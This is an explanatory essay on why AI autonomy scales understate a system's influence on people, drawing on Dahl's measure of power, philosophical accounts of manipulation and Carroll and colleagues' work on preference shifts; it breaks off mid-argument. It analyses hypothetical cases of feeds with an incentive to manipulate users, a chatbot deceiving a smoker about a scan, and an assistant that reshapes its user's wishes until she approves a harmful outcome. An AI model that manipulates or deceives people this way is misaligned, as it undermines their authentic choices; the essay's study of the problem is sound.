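# Why autonomy levels can understate an AI system's influence on people

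## Autonomy scales and where feeds and chatbots sit on them

An autonomy scale grades AI systems by how far they act without a human directing or approving each step. Each grade is called an autonomy level. Engineers drew up an early and widely copied scale in the 1970s for remote-controlled undersea machines. The car industry has had its own since 2014, and in the 2020s researchers wrote several for AI in general, partly to help developers and regulators decide how closely to watch a system.

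An autonomy level can be a poor guide to how much a system changes the people who use it. A social media feed picks and orders posts for millions of people every day, while an AI agent might file one employee's expenses by reading the receipts, filling in the claim and submitting it. Autonomy scales, as usually read, rank the agent higher because it completes a whole task while its user does something else, whereas the feed only shows posts to people, who then decide what to read. The number of people using a system doesn't affect its level. The agent's higher level therefore doesn't settle whether the feed has more influence, meaning the difference a system makes to what people believe, want or do.

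### Recommenders, chat advisors and agents

A recommender selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for a person to see. A social media platform's recommender is its feed. A typical recommender first narrows a huge stock of items to a few hundred candidates. It then predicts, for each candidate, how likely this particular person is to click, keep watching or reply, and sorts the candidates by a weighted mix of those predictions. Nobody at the company reviews the finished list before the user sees it.

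A chat advisor is a language model that answers a person's questions and takes no action outside the conversation. It may advise someone to refinance a mortgage, but that person still has to call the bank.

An agent carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's expenses software, with little step-by-step direction. The model picks an action, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the word still has no standard definition and that the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as one of five dimensions of being an agent,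 alongside interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behavior and coherence over time. The same model can be a chat advisor in one product and an agent in another, depending on what its developer has connected it to.

### From the seabed to the road

Modern autonomy scales descend from a report on underwater robots, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). It reviewed how people control remote vehicles with mechanical arms, and how that changes as the computer takes over more of the work. Its ten levels run from a human who does everything to a computer that decides and acts while ignoring the human. At the lower intermediate levels, the computer offers a full set of options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At higher levels, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, or unless the human vetoes it in time.

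Narrowing the options to a few is more or less what a recommender does, and it is the third level of ten.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A feed would rate near the top for the first two stages, since it does nearly all the gathering and sorting, and near the bottom for the last. Most later scales give a system one overall autonomy level, which hides the differences between stages.

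The best-known descendant is the scale for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the current edition of a standard that engineers call J3016 and that first came out in 2014. In *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019), the organisation calls it the industry's most-cited reference for what automated vehicles can do. It has six levels:

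- At Level 0 the driver does all the driving.
- At Level 1 a single automated system assists.
- At Level 2 several automated functions work together, but the driver has to stay engaged.
- At Level 3 the car handles everything under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over.
- At Level 4 it needs no driver under specified conditions.
- At Level 5 it needs no driver at all.

Autonomy levels work well for cars because a Level 1 car and a Level 5 car each carry a handful of people down similar roads. The levels leave out how many people a system affects, which matters little when that number hardly varies. AI researchers borrowed the idea for systems that can affect anywhere from one person to a large part of the world's population.

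### The six levels in "Levels of AGI"

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the driving levels as a precedent in *Position: Levels of AGI* (2024). They wanted a common way to describe progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, counts the result among the most cited recent attempts to define AGI.

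"Levels of AGI" uses its main grid to classify AI systems by performance, measured against skilled adults, and generality, the breadth of tasks a system can handle. A separate table defines six levels of autonomy, which describe how a person and an AI system work together.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Examples | Example risks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching on paper; typing in a text editor | Only those of the status quo |
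| 1: AI as a Tool | The human controls the task and automates mundane parts | Using a search engine, a grammar checker or a translation app | De-skilling; disruption of established industries |
| 2: AI as a Consultant | The AI takes a substantive role, but only when a human invokes it | Having a language model summarize documents; generating code; consuming most entertainment via a sophisticated recommender | Over-trust; radicalization; targeted manipulation |
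| 3: AI as a Collaborator | Human and AI are equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training with a chess-playing AI; socializing with AI-generated personalities | Anthropomorphization, including one-sided emotional attachment; rapid societal change |
| 4: AI as an Expert | The AI drives; the human guides, gives feedback or does sub-tasks | Advancing scientific discovery, as in protein folding | Societal-scale ennui; mass labor displacement; decline of human exceptionalism |
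| 5: AI as an Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants | Misalignment; concentration of power |

The expenses agent is at Level 4 or 5, depending on whether its user still gives it any guidance. Morris and colleagues marked Level 5 as "not yet unlocked" and kept that label in a September 2025 revision. The feed is at Level 2, in the same cell as a language model that summarizes documents on request. A chat advisor also fits most naturally there.

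Radicalization and targeted manipulation, which appear in that row, are about as serious as any risk in the table below Level 5. Morris and colleagues attach them to systems two levels above pencil and paper, so they plainly did not think that a low autonomy level makes a system harmless.

Concentration of power, by contrast, appears only at Level 5. This fits feeds less well, because a company that decides what hundreds of millions of people see each day seems to hold some concentrated power already, whatever the level of its software. But the column only gives examples of the risks each level introduces, so Morris and colleagues have not ruled out a risk at Level 2 by omitting it there. They also don't rank the risks by size. Still, someone who skims the table from top to bottom will conclude that power over society becomes a risk only with agents.

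The number of users appears nowhere in the framework, and for the capability grades this is deliberate. One of the six principles behind them is to rate potential, not deployment, so a system that can demonstrably do a set of tasks to a given standard earns the grade even if nobody has released it. Morris and colleagues give the example of defining AGI by the share of human labor it has replaced, which would make the grade depend on laws, social acceptance and ethical concerns unrelated to the technology. The principle also lets evaluators test for dangerous abilities in a sealed environment before any release. This is sensible for measuring progress towards AGI, but it means that a model gets the same grade whether it has ten testers or a billion users.

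The autonomy levels describe how people actually use a deployed system, but they consider only one person's use at a time. The entry for recommenders describes someone who gets most of their entertainment through them, and the level would stay at 2 even if a hundred million more people did the same.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of grade settles how risky a system is. They write that interface, task, scenario and end user all have "substantial bearing on risk", and that designers may well choose a lower autonomy level than the technology allows. They give the example of a future in which fully self-driving cars are everywhere and people still drive manual ones for lessons, licence exams or fun.

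### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, build a scale around the person at the other end. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement, and they name each of their five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. (The word "consultant" has switched sides. For Morris and colleagues the AI is the consultant, at Level 2; for Feng and colleagues the user is, at Level 3.)

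"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" follows one request through all five levels, keeping the model and tools the same. A user asks for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. As an operator, the user plans the research and does the searching, while the agent suggests queries and summarizes a report when asked. As a collaborator, the user edits a shared plan, splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. As a consultant, the user comments on the agent's plan and findings but can't take over the work. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, for instance at a login screen, or needs approval for something consequential. As an observer, the user can read an activity log and switch the agent off.

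The example supports the paper's main claim, that autonomy is a design decision, because the model's ability is the same at every level. A developer can keep a very capable system at Level 1 by making it wait for instructions, and a system with limited ability can run unattended at Level 5 if the job is simple enough.

Feng and colleagues list submitting a chatbot prompt as one way to summon a Level 1 system, so a chat advisor belongs at their lowest level. They place OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf, at Level 2. An expenses agent that pauses only for a signature would be at Level 4.

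"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes a way to measure an agent's level. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a success threshold, it counts as Level 5. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals, then feedback, then more hands-on help, round by round, until the agent reaches the threshold. The least involvement it needs to get there determines its level. A third party could then issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which the agent may operate.

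In this procedure, the evaluator records how much help the agent needed from the user, but not how the agent affected the user. Two chat advisors that need equally frequent prompting would get the same certificate, even if one considerably changed its users' political opinions and the other did not change them. This omission is not a flaw in a test of autonomy, but it means the certificate does not measure anything else.

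Feng and colleagues recognize a form of this problem in the published version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They compare a Level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a Level 4 agent that can't. A safety framework might class the Level 5 agent as more dangerous, but they argue that the two carry similar risks in practice if the Level 4 agent only needs a user to click "approve".

### Four dimensions and the efficacy matrix

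Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, come closest to grading a system's effects. They score AI systems on four dimensions. The first, autonomy, adapts the driving scale and runs from A.0, where a system can act only as its principal (the person or group in charge of it) dictates, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. Two of the others are goal complexity, which is how far a system can break a large aim into smaller ones and manage them together, and generality, which is how many kinds of task it can handle.

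The remaining dimension, efficacy, is a system's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal impact on it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score it by the degree of impact and the kind of environment. The degree of impact ranges from none, for a system that only observes, through constrained and intermediate to comprehensive. A simulated environment is closed, like a game. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its outputs and decide what to do about them. In a physical environment, the system acts on things directly.

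| Kind of environment | Observation only | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A system's efficacy level is *i* + *j*, where *i* is 1, 2 or 3 for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact, and *j* is 0, 1 or 2 for a simulated, mediated or physical environment. Pure observers are the exception and always score zero. Feeds and chat advisors both work in mediated environments, so they score one level below a physical system with the same degree of impact, and they can never score above E.4, however large their effects. A robot vacuum cleaner (constrained impact, physical environment) would score E.3, the same as a feed that had made "substantial and enduring change" to its surroundings, which is how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel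 describe intermediate impact.

Their examples show why they apply the discount. A financial AI that recommends trades differs from one that executes them, and a medical AI that suggests a diagnosis differs from one that administers the drug. In each pair, the first system can cause harm only if a person acts on its output, and that person can refuse. Physical effects are also harder to undo.

This discount makes sense when the concern is the trade or the drug, but less sense when the concern is the effect on the person. If someone adopts a new political belief after a year of scrolling, the change in that person is the outcome, and there was no intermediary who could have refused it. The matrix has no row for this case, so it falls under "mediated" and gets the discount.

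The matrix also leaves out the number of people affected. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scores as rough initial guidance and say that further dimensions, including speed, reversibility and scale of impact, could improve them. Later in the paper they write that building AI agents into services with hundreds of millions of users leads to "dramatic spikes in efficacy". That is surely right, but in the matrix, wider use changes a system's score only if it also moves the system one column to the right, from constrained to intermediate impact.

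Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the four dimensions to real systems. ChatGPT-3.5, the chat-only version of OpenAI's model, gets A.2 for autonomy, E.2 for efficacy, GC.3 for goal complexity and G.3 for generality. Its efficacy is classed as constrained and mediated. They write that the model can affect how people think and decide but cannot act online or in the physical world without human help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, an early agent, scores one level higher on everything except generality, where the two tie. A Waymo driverless car gets A.4 and E.4. AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, gets A.3, so it ranks higher on autonomy than a chatbot that talks to the general public about any topic. That ranking is correct for autonomy, because AlphaGo picks its own moves while ChatGPT-3.5 waits for a prompt.

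### What the scales are for, and why low is not zero

None of these authors offers an autonomy level as a measure of influence on people. Morris and colleagues want to give people a shared vocabulary for AI progress and prompt them to think about how people and AI should work together. Feng and colleagues want developers to choose a level deliberately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want oversight that fits the system, and they use all four of their dimensions to work out what fits. For example, they use efficacy to judge how much risk a system poses and generality to judge how widely trouble could spread. They also want developers to redo the profile when the deployment changes.

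The autonomy score can be misleading on its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose stronger oversight as autonomy rises, with perhaps only periodic review at A.1 and continuous monitoring at A.4. A regulator who considered only the autonomy score would therefore assign ChatGPT-3.5 relatively light oversight.

On these scales, feeds and chat advisors have low autonomy rather than none, so it is imprecise to say that systems with no autonomy can sway millions. Morris and colleagues place recommenders at Level 2 and reserve Level 0 for tasks done without AI. Feng and colleagues have no Level 0. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have one, but they put ChatGPT-3.5 two levels above it.

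Feeds could arguably be graded a good deal higher. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It has low agency because it can do so little, but its autonomy may still be high if it runs continuously in the background, doing large volumes of calculations without a user's supervision. They don't discuss feeds, but the description fits feeds rather well. A feed can only put items in order, and it does this around the clock without anyone approving the results. Its grade therefore depends on how the task is defined. The feed is a consultant if the task is a person's evening of entertainment, because the person makes most of the choices, but it ranks higher if the task is ordering the posts, since the person contributes only clicks.

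## What influence on a person is, and when it is objectionable

Regrading the feed would still not show how much it changes the people who scroll through it. That requires a separate measure, and political science has had a usable one since the 1950s, which compares what people do with what they would have done otherwise. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl wanted a definition precise enough to rank American senators by their power over, say, foreign policy. He started with a man on a street corner who commands every passing driver to keep to the right. The drivers all do so, but the man has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who makes traffic turn at a junction does have power over the drivers, because they would normally have gone straight.

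Dahl turned this into a subtraction:

*M* = P(*x* | *w*) − P(*x* | not *w*)

Here *w* is one person's action, *x* is another person's response, and P(*x* | *w*) is the probability of that response given *w*. *M*, from the German *Macht*, is the amount of power. In one of Dahl's examples, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for it on television and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't, so *M* is 0.3. In another, a student named Jones has a 0.01 chance of reading a book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor doesn't change that chance, so *M* is zero. A threat to fail him raises it to 0.99, so *M* is 0.98.

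*M* can be negative, as in Dahl's example of a father whose son goes swimming every time he is asked to mow the lawn. *M* does not depend on anyone's intentions, so it is easy to apply to software. It is zero whenever the person would have responded the same way anyway. A feed that shows bicycle reviews to people who had already decided to buy a bicycle is like the man on the street corner, however well its recommendations match what they buy.

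Dahl confined his definition to relations between people, and he used "power", "influence" and "control" more or less interchangeably. To apply his definition to an AI system, we can let *w* be running the system, or running one version of it. Influence is then the difference the system makes to what a person believes, wants or does, compared with what would have happened without it or with a different version. Influence in this sense is a change that actually occurs, while performative power is the largest average change an operator could cause by changing its algorithm, whether or not it does so.

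### What changes, and in how many people

Dahl's response *x* is an action. Influence in the wider sense also covers beliefs and preferences, and each can change without the others. A post about tomorrow's bus strike changes what a commuter believes, and so what she does, but she still wants to be at work by nine. A form can change only a choice. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that far more people register as organ donors when the form signs them up by default, because opting out takes effort. Few of them need to have changed their minds about donation. A year of watching running videos may leave someone wanting to run a marathon, which is an induced preference shift.

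Preference shifts are probably the hardest of these changes to undo. Someone whose wants have changed judges the change by their new wants, so they have no obvious reason to reverse it. By contrast, a commuter can check whether the strike is real, and a reluctant donor can tick a box.

These are difficult to tell apart in data. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, warn that the standard methods for learning what people want also pick up their moods, appetites, biases and mistaken beliefs. For example, a person who turns down breakfast because they have just eaten may still like breakfast as much as before. Carroll and colleagues therefore use the term "cognitive state", which includes everything that affects how a person rates an outcome. A change in what someone clicks on may reflect a change in any part of that state.

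Influence on a population can differ from influence on the individuals in it. Suppose a feed moves half its users a little to the left and the other half equally far to the right. The average stays the same even though every user has changed. The two effects can also run in opposite directions. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, notes that a recommender may push everyone towards the same things they had never tried. Each user's tastes then become broader while the population becomes more alike.

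Adding up a system's influence over everyone it reaches gives its aggregate influence, but this works for only one kind of outcome at a time. Votes, for example, cannot be added to hours of lost sleep. Dahl saw this problem early. He could get nearly all of ten students to come in for a Friday afternoon exam when they would rather have left for New York, and the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. Dahl thought that any answer about which of them had more power would be arbitrary, because there is no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale.

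### Compared with what?

Every estimate of influence depends on a comparison, and changing the comparison can completely change the answer. Suppose that 30% of a feed's users believe, after a year, that crime in their city is rising. Carroll et al. (2023) list four things that "no recommender" could mean, and the table gives an invented result for each.

| What the users would have had instead | Share who would believe it | Influence of the current feed |
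|---|---|---|
| No platform at all | 20% | +10 points |
| The same posts in random order | 15% | +15 points |
| The same posts, newest first | 25% | +5 points |
| A competitor's feed | 34% | −4 points |

None of these is the true influence of the feed. Someone who is thinking of deleting their account needs the first row, and an engineer choosing between two rankings needs the third. If the company shut down and its users all moved to the competitor, the belief would become more common, so a legislator who relied on the first row would be misled about the effect of a shutdown.

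"No platform" is also vague. People who leave a feed watch television or talk to friends who may still be on it, so the effect of one person leaving can differ from the effect of everyone leaving. The rows that change only the order of the same posts have the advantage of separating the ranking's influence from that of the posts' authors.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) use the no-system comparison in their formal work. They define the "natural" evolution of a person's preferences as the probability distribution over the paths those preferences could take if the system followed a policy of doing nothing. An AI system influences the person if it produces any other distribution. This definition is broader than Dahl's subtraction because it covers changes in every part of the path, not only in the chance of one response. They accept that "doing nothing" is hard to define for a real product.

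### How influence and autonomy come apart

With influence defined this way, it is easy to construct cases in which it has nothing to do with a system's autonomy level. Take a robot in a sealed warehouse that plans its own routes, repairs itself and sorts crates for years without anyone directing or checking it. It would be at or near the top of any autonomy scale. If nobody receives the crates or knows that the robot exists, it has no influence on anyone. (The seal has to be that tight. An ordinary warehouse robot affects what its former human colleagues do for a living.)

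A printed map has no autonomy. Suppose every walker in a valley uses the same map, and it shows only one of two equally good paths to the summit. If 95% of them take that path, and 50% would have taken it with a map that showed both, the map's influence on the choice of path is 0.45 per walker. A feed is more like the map than the robot because it has a low autonomy level and many users.

If everyone ignores an adviser, people do the same thing whether or not the advice arrives, so *M* is zero. This holds whether the adviser speaks only when asked or is software that constantly sends out recommendations without anyone's approval. Autonomy can therefore vary across its whole scale without changing influence. Both can also be high, as with an agent that runs its own political messaging campaign and wins votes with it.

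The walkers' route depends on the map, no matter who is to blame for it. One could still attribute all of the map's influence to the cartographer. Dahl has a similar case, in which a company's staff obey every policy the president announces, but the head of sales suggested each of those policies to him first. Responsibility does belong to the cartographer, but an autonomy level is a property of the system, not its makers, so a fair comparison needs a figure for the system's influence too.

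These cases establish only that the two quantities can differ. Among real systems they might still tend to rise and fall together.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

Objections to influence usually concern how it works, not the fact that it exists. A teacher who had no influence on pupils would be bad at the job, and Carroll et al. (2023) make the same point about software that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises, which would be useless if it did not change the pupil's beliefs about maths.

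Carroll and colleagues (2023) sort the main kinds of influence by whether the person is aware of the influence and assents to it. Influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it, and coercion if they know about it but don't assent. Coercion leaves someone's reasoning intact but takes away every acceptable option except one, as with a robber's "your money or your life". Manipulation falls under influence that the person is unaware of. Deception, which is intentionally getting someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false, is a special case of manipulation. Manipulators can also use true statements. For example, mentioning recent crashes that really happened may be enough to keep someone off a plane.

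Defining manipulation as hidden influence is probably too simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) points to nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which are almost impossible to miss and fall short of coercion, but which most people would still call manipulative. Philosophers have tried several other definitions, and each one leaves something out.

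Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Read strictly, this definition covers subliminal advertising (if it worked) but hardly anything that people do to each other in ordinary life. If it includes any influence that is not rational, it covers far too much, including graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

Others see manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous. The faulty state need not be a false belief. In Robert Noggle's version, attention is faulty when it dwells on something that matters little to the choice at hand. But the trickery view doesn't cover nagging, which involves no trick. A third family of accounts can handle nagging because it treats manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. The standard example is a doctor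 who lets her patient see that she will be upset if he refuses the drug. These accounts fit Iago poorly, however, because he tricks Othello rather than pressuring him.

Michael Klenk focuses instead on the manipulator's attitude. He holds that a manipulator doesn't care whether the method of influence shows the other person any reason to do, think or feel as the manipulator wishes. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen doubt that any definition will work, and Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features that an act can have more or less of. Klenk's account seems to fit feeds best. A feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks does so regardless of whether a post gives anyone a good reason for anything, even if no one planned to deceive.

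### A feed that no one designed to manipulate

A company might train a feed to get as many clicks as possible, with nobody there wanting to change anyone's politics. If angry posts get more clicks, the feed will rank them higher, and after a year some users could have noticeably angrier politics than they would otherwise have had. Carroll et al. (2023) break the concept of manipulation down into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and the feed fits each to a different degree.

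A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way if that behaviour would earn it more reward in training. Researchers check for an incentive by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the system's decisions, the things they affect and the reward. If a path leads from the decisions to the reward through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to affect that state of mind. A feed trained on the sum of clicks over time has such an incentive, because its rankings affect the user's mood and opinions, which affect later clicks. Whether a system has an incentive doesn't by itself establish whether it will behave manipulatively, because training may never find the rewarded behaviour, and a system with random settings could behave manipulatively by chance without any incentive.

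It is more doubtful that a feed has intent. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent when its behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. A program that scores posts one by one for likely clicks has no obvious plan to change anyone's politics. One proposed test is whether the action was at least as good as the alternatives according to the system's own model of the world, but nobody knows how to extract such a model from most feeds. Another is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A feed that engineers retrain every day on fresh clicks arguably passes this test, because the angry posts would drop in the ranking once people stopped clicking on them. On that reading, though, the intent belongs to the whole routine of ranking and retraining, including the engineers.

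Whether influence counts as covert depends on what people have to be unaware of. Users know that a feed chooses their posts, but few know what it responds to, and even its designers don't fully understand that. Carroll and his co-authors doubt that any one answer fits every setting. Surveys won't easily settle the question, because asking people whether a system has changed them makes some of them more inclined to say yes. Still, covertness matters mainly because a user who doesn't know that the ranking favours anger can hardly consent to it or resist it.

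The remaining criterion is harm, which raises the problem of comparison again. If harm means being worse off than before, any change might count, though people change in a year anyway and some changes are good, such as being better informed. If harm means being worse off than without the feed, someone has to estimate what those users would have become, and then make a political judgement about whether angrier politics is worse. Harm may not even be necessary for influence to be objectionable, since some people regard the organ donor form as manipulation that does good.

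So the feed meets the incentive criterion and mostly meets the covertness criterion. Whether it causes harm is disputed, and whether it counts as manipulation depends largely on intent. The Stanford entry sets out four options: drop the requirement of intent, keep it and conclude that the algorithm does not manipulate, say that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care. Blaming the designers has the practical advantage of identifying someone who could have checked the algorithm.

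Some influence on people is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse every instance of it. The designers could argue that posts must appear in some order and that every order influences people. Defenders of "nudges", small changes to how a choice is presented, have argued similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. He uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Jones is still to blame for that bump, even though some bumping was inevitable. The company in the example differs from Jones because it pushed no one on purpose. It is more like a careless passenger who bumps into many people.

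### Authenticity and agency

A common explanation of what is wrong with manipulation is that it damages human autonomy, a person's ability to form their own beliefs and values and act on them. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides this ability into two parts. Authenticity means that the beliefs, values and motives are really the person's own and not the product of manipulation or distortion. Agency means that the person can act on them and has meaningful options. (Feng and colleagues used "agency" for something a machine has; Prunkl's agency belongs to people.)

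A person can lose either one and keep the other. In one of Prunkl's examples, a racially biased algorithm prevents patients from getting health care. These patients know what they want but can't have it. A user whose feed has led him to despise his neighbours still has every option he had before.

This distinction explains much of what autonomy scales miss. The scales measure how much a human still decides or approves. Leaving the final step to a human protects that person's agency, but not their authenticity if the system has already shaped the values they use to decide. Someone who reads every recommendation and freely accepts it has full agency, even though the system's influence may be why they accept it.

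Varshney argues that recommenders evidently deprive their users of liberty, which he defines as independence from controlling influences. That seems hasty, because not all influence is control. A librarian's display table influences what people borrow, but few would say it controls them. We need a way to tell a distorting influence from an ordinary one.

Prunkl takes hers from the philosopher John Christman: a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically. It follows that watching what users do is not enough, and that someone has to ask them. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, add that the person must at least be able to become aware that their values have shifted, since nobody can assess a change they can't detect. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with the help of a language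 model that had a built-in slant. When the slant matched their own opinion, only 10% of them noticed it. (Studies of chatbot conversations use a related notion, situational disempowerment, for exchanges that leave people with distorted beliefs, values that are not their own or actions at odds with their values.)

### When the system has changed the judge

Reflection is a weaker safeguard if the system has also changed the person who reflects. Carroll and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem. In the standard model of an AI that acts over time, a single fixed reward function rates every action. In their model, the person's cognitive state, θ, can change in response to what the AI does, and each state has its own reward function, *R*θ, so each self the person might become can rate the same action differently. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according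 to all of these reward functions.

Their example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer, or leave him alone. As he is now, Bob rates each round of conspiracy content at −100 and each round of being left alone at 10. As a believer he would rate them at 100 and −100. Over five rounds the totals are:

| Who judges | Five rounds of conspiracy content | Five rounds of being left alone |
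|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | −500 | 50 |
| Bob as a believer | 500 | −500 |

Most people will side with Bob's earlier self. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she is up and energized, she is glad of the nudge and wants it the next time too. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana exactly the same ratings as Bob. Many people who side with Bob's earlier self will side with Diana's later one, so no rule based only on the ratings can get both cases right. The cases differ in what the influence does and in what people think of conspiracy theories and exercise.

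The earlier self has an obvious claim to be the standard for judging a system's influence, since the system hasn't affected it yet. But the earlier self may be in a bad state. Charlie goes to a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served the earlier Charlie would encourage those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. The earlier self can also be wrong about what life will be like. In a case that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. His assistant could motivate him to become one. Judged by what the earlier Derek wants, it should do so and keep him writing poetry, however miserable he gets.

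If we judge a system's influence by whether people approve of it afterward, the system can easily pass by changing them until they approve. For example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for junk food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly, content and without guilt, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

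Informed endorsement is an attempt to avoid siding with either self by asking what the person would approve of if they knew the facts and thought it over. This handles Alice fairly well, provided that someone tells her what the assistant did and what her diet is doing to her. Bob's case is harder because once he is a believer he will reflect as a believer, and may dismiss the facts as part of the plot. One could ask instead what a fully informed, calm and impartial Bob would approve of, but no actual person is ever in that condition, and whoever describes this ideal Bob has already decided much of what Bob should think. A more modest proposal, in a 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues, is to ask people in advance how they would like to be influenced, for instance how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and to ask again afterwards whether they approve of how they changed.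 Bob's conversion would fail the first question, but so would Diana's exercise.

The remaining candidate for a baseline is the person as they would have been without the system. Researchers have tried to compute such baselines for recommenders, to identify which preference shifts are safe. This allows for people changing on their own, but they don't always change for the better. The baseline can therefore protect people from a system's influence, but it can't show when that influence improves them. If someone was drifting towards a violent movement, he would be judged against the values he would have held as a recruit, so turning him away from it wouldn't count in the system's favor.

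Carroll and colleagues (2024) also propose a cautious rule, under which influence is unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become rates the outcome at least as highly as what would have happened had the system done nothing. In both Bob's and Diana's cases, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence that people would object to or rules out so much that the system is of little use. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose values are changing without any theory of how to do it.

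In practice, the four verdicts agree more often than these cases suggest, because philosophers choose examples where they disagree. If the earlier self, the later self and the well-informed self all approve of a change, it would be odd to object to it merely because it wouldn't have happened otherwise. Somebody has to make a value judgement when these selves disagree, and calling the result "user satisfaction" hides who made that judgement.

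### Influence that helps

Suppose a chatbot's advice raises a smoker's chance of quitting within a year from 5% to 15%. *M* would be 0.10, which is real influence over something that matters. If she asked for the help, this influence is hard to object to, because she wanted to quit, is glad afterwards that she did, and would still endorse it if she knew all the facts.

Suppose instead that she did not want to stop smoking, and the chatbot changed her mind with accurate information about her risks. This is ordinary persuasion, even if her earlier self might have preferred to be left alone. Photographs of diseased lungs would appeal more to her feelings than to her reasoning, but they are not obviously manipulative. If the chatbot falsely told her that her last scan showed a shadow on her lung, it would be deceiving her, or at least doing what would count as deception in a person. That would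 be true even if she quit, lived to ninety and later forgave the company.

Manipulation can support a person's own decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend may well have been right to do it, but an honest way would still have been better. The same goes for a chatbot that plays on the smoker's guilt to get her through a bad weekend without smoking. If each of these methods raised the smoker's chance of quitting by ten percentage points, *M* would be 0.10 for all of them, including the lie about the scan.

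## The argument that a system without autonomy can influence people more than an agent

A chatbot that raises a smoker's chance of quitting by ten percentage points has very little aggregate influence if she is its only user. If ten million smokers use it and it works equally well on all of them, a million more people quit. Its autonomy level is the same in both cases. The argument that a system with little autonomy can influence people more than an agent starts from cases like this, and it has four premises:

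1. An autonomy level describes who decides and who acts within an interaction between a person and a system.
2. Aggregate influence depends on how many people a system reaches, how often it reaches them, how much each exposure changes them, how long the change lasts, and whether the changes point the same way.
3. The facts in premise 1 don't fix the quantities in premise 2.
4. A human's approval doesn't cancel a system's influence if the system supplied the evidence on which the human decides.

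It follows that a system at a low autonomy level can have more aggregate influence than an agent at a high one. ("Without autonomy" is shorthand here for "with little autonomy".)

The first premise is nearly true by definition. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) match autonomy most closely to directness of impact, the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human in between. Directness is separate from size, so a direct effect can be tiny.

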